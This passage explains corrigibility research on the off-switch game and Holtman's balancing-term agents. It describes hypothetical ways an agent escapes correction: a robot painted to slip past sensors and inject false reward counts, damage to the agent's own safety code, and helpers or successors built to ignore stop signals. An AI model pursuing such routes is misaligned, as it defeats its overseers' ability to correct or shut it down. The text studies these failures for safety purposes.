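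In the off-switch game, a faulty sensor has the same effect as an unreliable person. If the person errs 5 per cent of the time and the sensor independently reverses 5 per cent of their decisions, the robot receives the wrong decision 9.5 per cent of the time. At q = 0.6, the robot still does better by waiting, with an expected utility of about 5, but at q = 0.95 it does better by acting at once. A robot that knows its sensor is poor therefore has less reason to listen to the person. The self-modification theorem does not cover this case, because its model does not include other people changing the agent.

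### A wrong self-model

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which of its actions would change it. They mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes how it later acts. If its self-model leaves out this effect, the rover is an ignorant agent with respect to rocks, even if it correctly rejects every harmful change to its code.

Holtman's proofs assume that nothing in the world can damage the agent's computer. To make this roughly true, he would put the computer in a separate building, with sensors covering a five-metre zone around it, and penalise the agent for anything that enters the zone. He would also cap the reward from the agent's car counter so that the penalty could outweigh any gain from tampering with the computer.

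The penalty works only if the agent predicts it. In Holtman's example, the agent considers painting pink polka dots on a robot and sending it into the computer building to inject false car counts. The learned model has no data on such a robot and estimates only a 0.027 per cent chance per time step that the sensors will detect it. A 10,000-point penalty then reduces the expected score by only 2.7 points per step, so the agent might go ahead. If the robot damages the software that contains the balancing term, the proof no longer applies to the agent.

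Holtman considers this particular mistake unlikely, and engineers could test for similar ones in simulation.

### Successors and helpers

An agent may also build other agents, and stopping the original may not stop them. The self-modification theorem covers changes to the agent's own policy. A realistic agent that builds a separate machine has reason to make it serve the agent's present goals, which may include resisting correction.

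Holtman simulated a factory agent that can build a second production line, controlled by a helper that makes only petrol cars. The agent can choose a helper that obeys a stop signal or, for the same price, one that ignores it. Without the balancing term, the agent chooses the helper that obeys, because it foresees that petrol cars will lose it points after the change. The balancing term removes this reason, so the safer agent is indifferent between the two helpers. The penalty for losing the ability to do well after the change restores the preference for a helper that people can stop.

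That penalty does not cover every helper. The output of a production line that makes only petrol engines never counts as a petrol car, so the agent loses nothing if the line runs forever. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer helpers they can redirect, because their own plans may change. But he says the mathematics of this problem is largely unsolved, and notes that in some competitive situations an agent may do best by creating a helper that nobody can stop.

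The basic off-switch game involves one robot and one proposed action, so it does not cover successors. A robot that is unsure whether an action is good might create a simpler program to do the job, one that treats its instruction as certainly correct. That program would have no reason to wait for a person's decision, even though the robot that created it did.

With an explicit planner, engineers can easily add a precondition to the action `build(x)` that x must have a working stop function, and then check that every plan respects it. Deciding what counts as building a helper is harder. Holtman imagines the agent subsidising a hobby club whose members enjoy making petrol engines. Stopping the agent could end the subsidy, but the members might continue with their own money, and it is unclear whether an order to stop the agent should apply to them.
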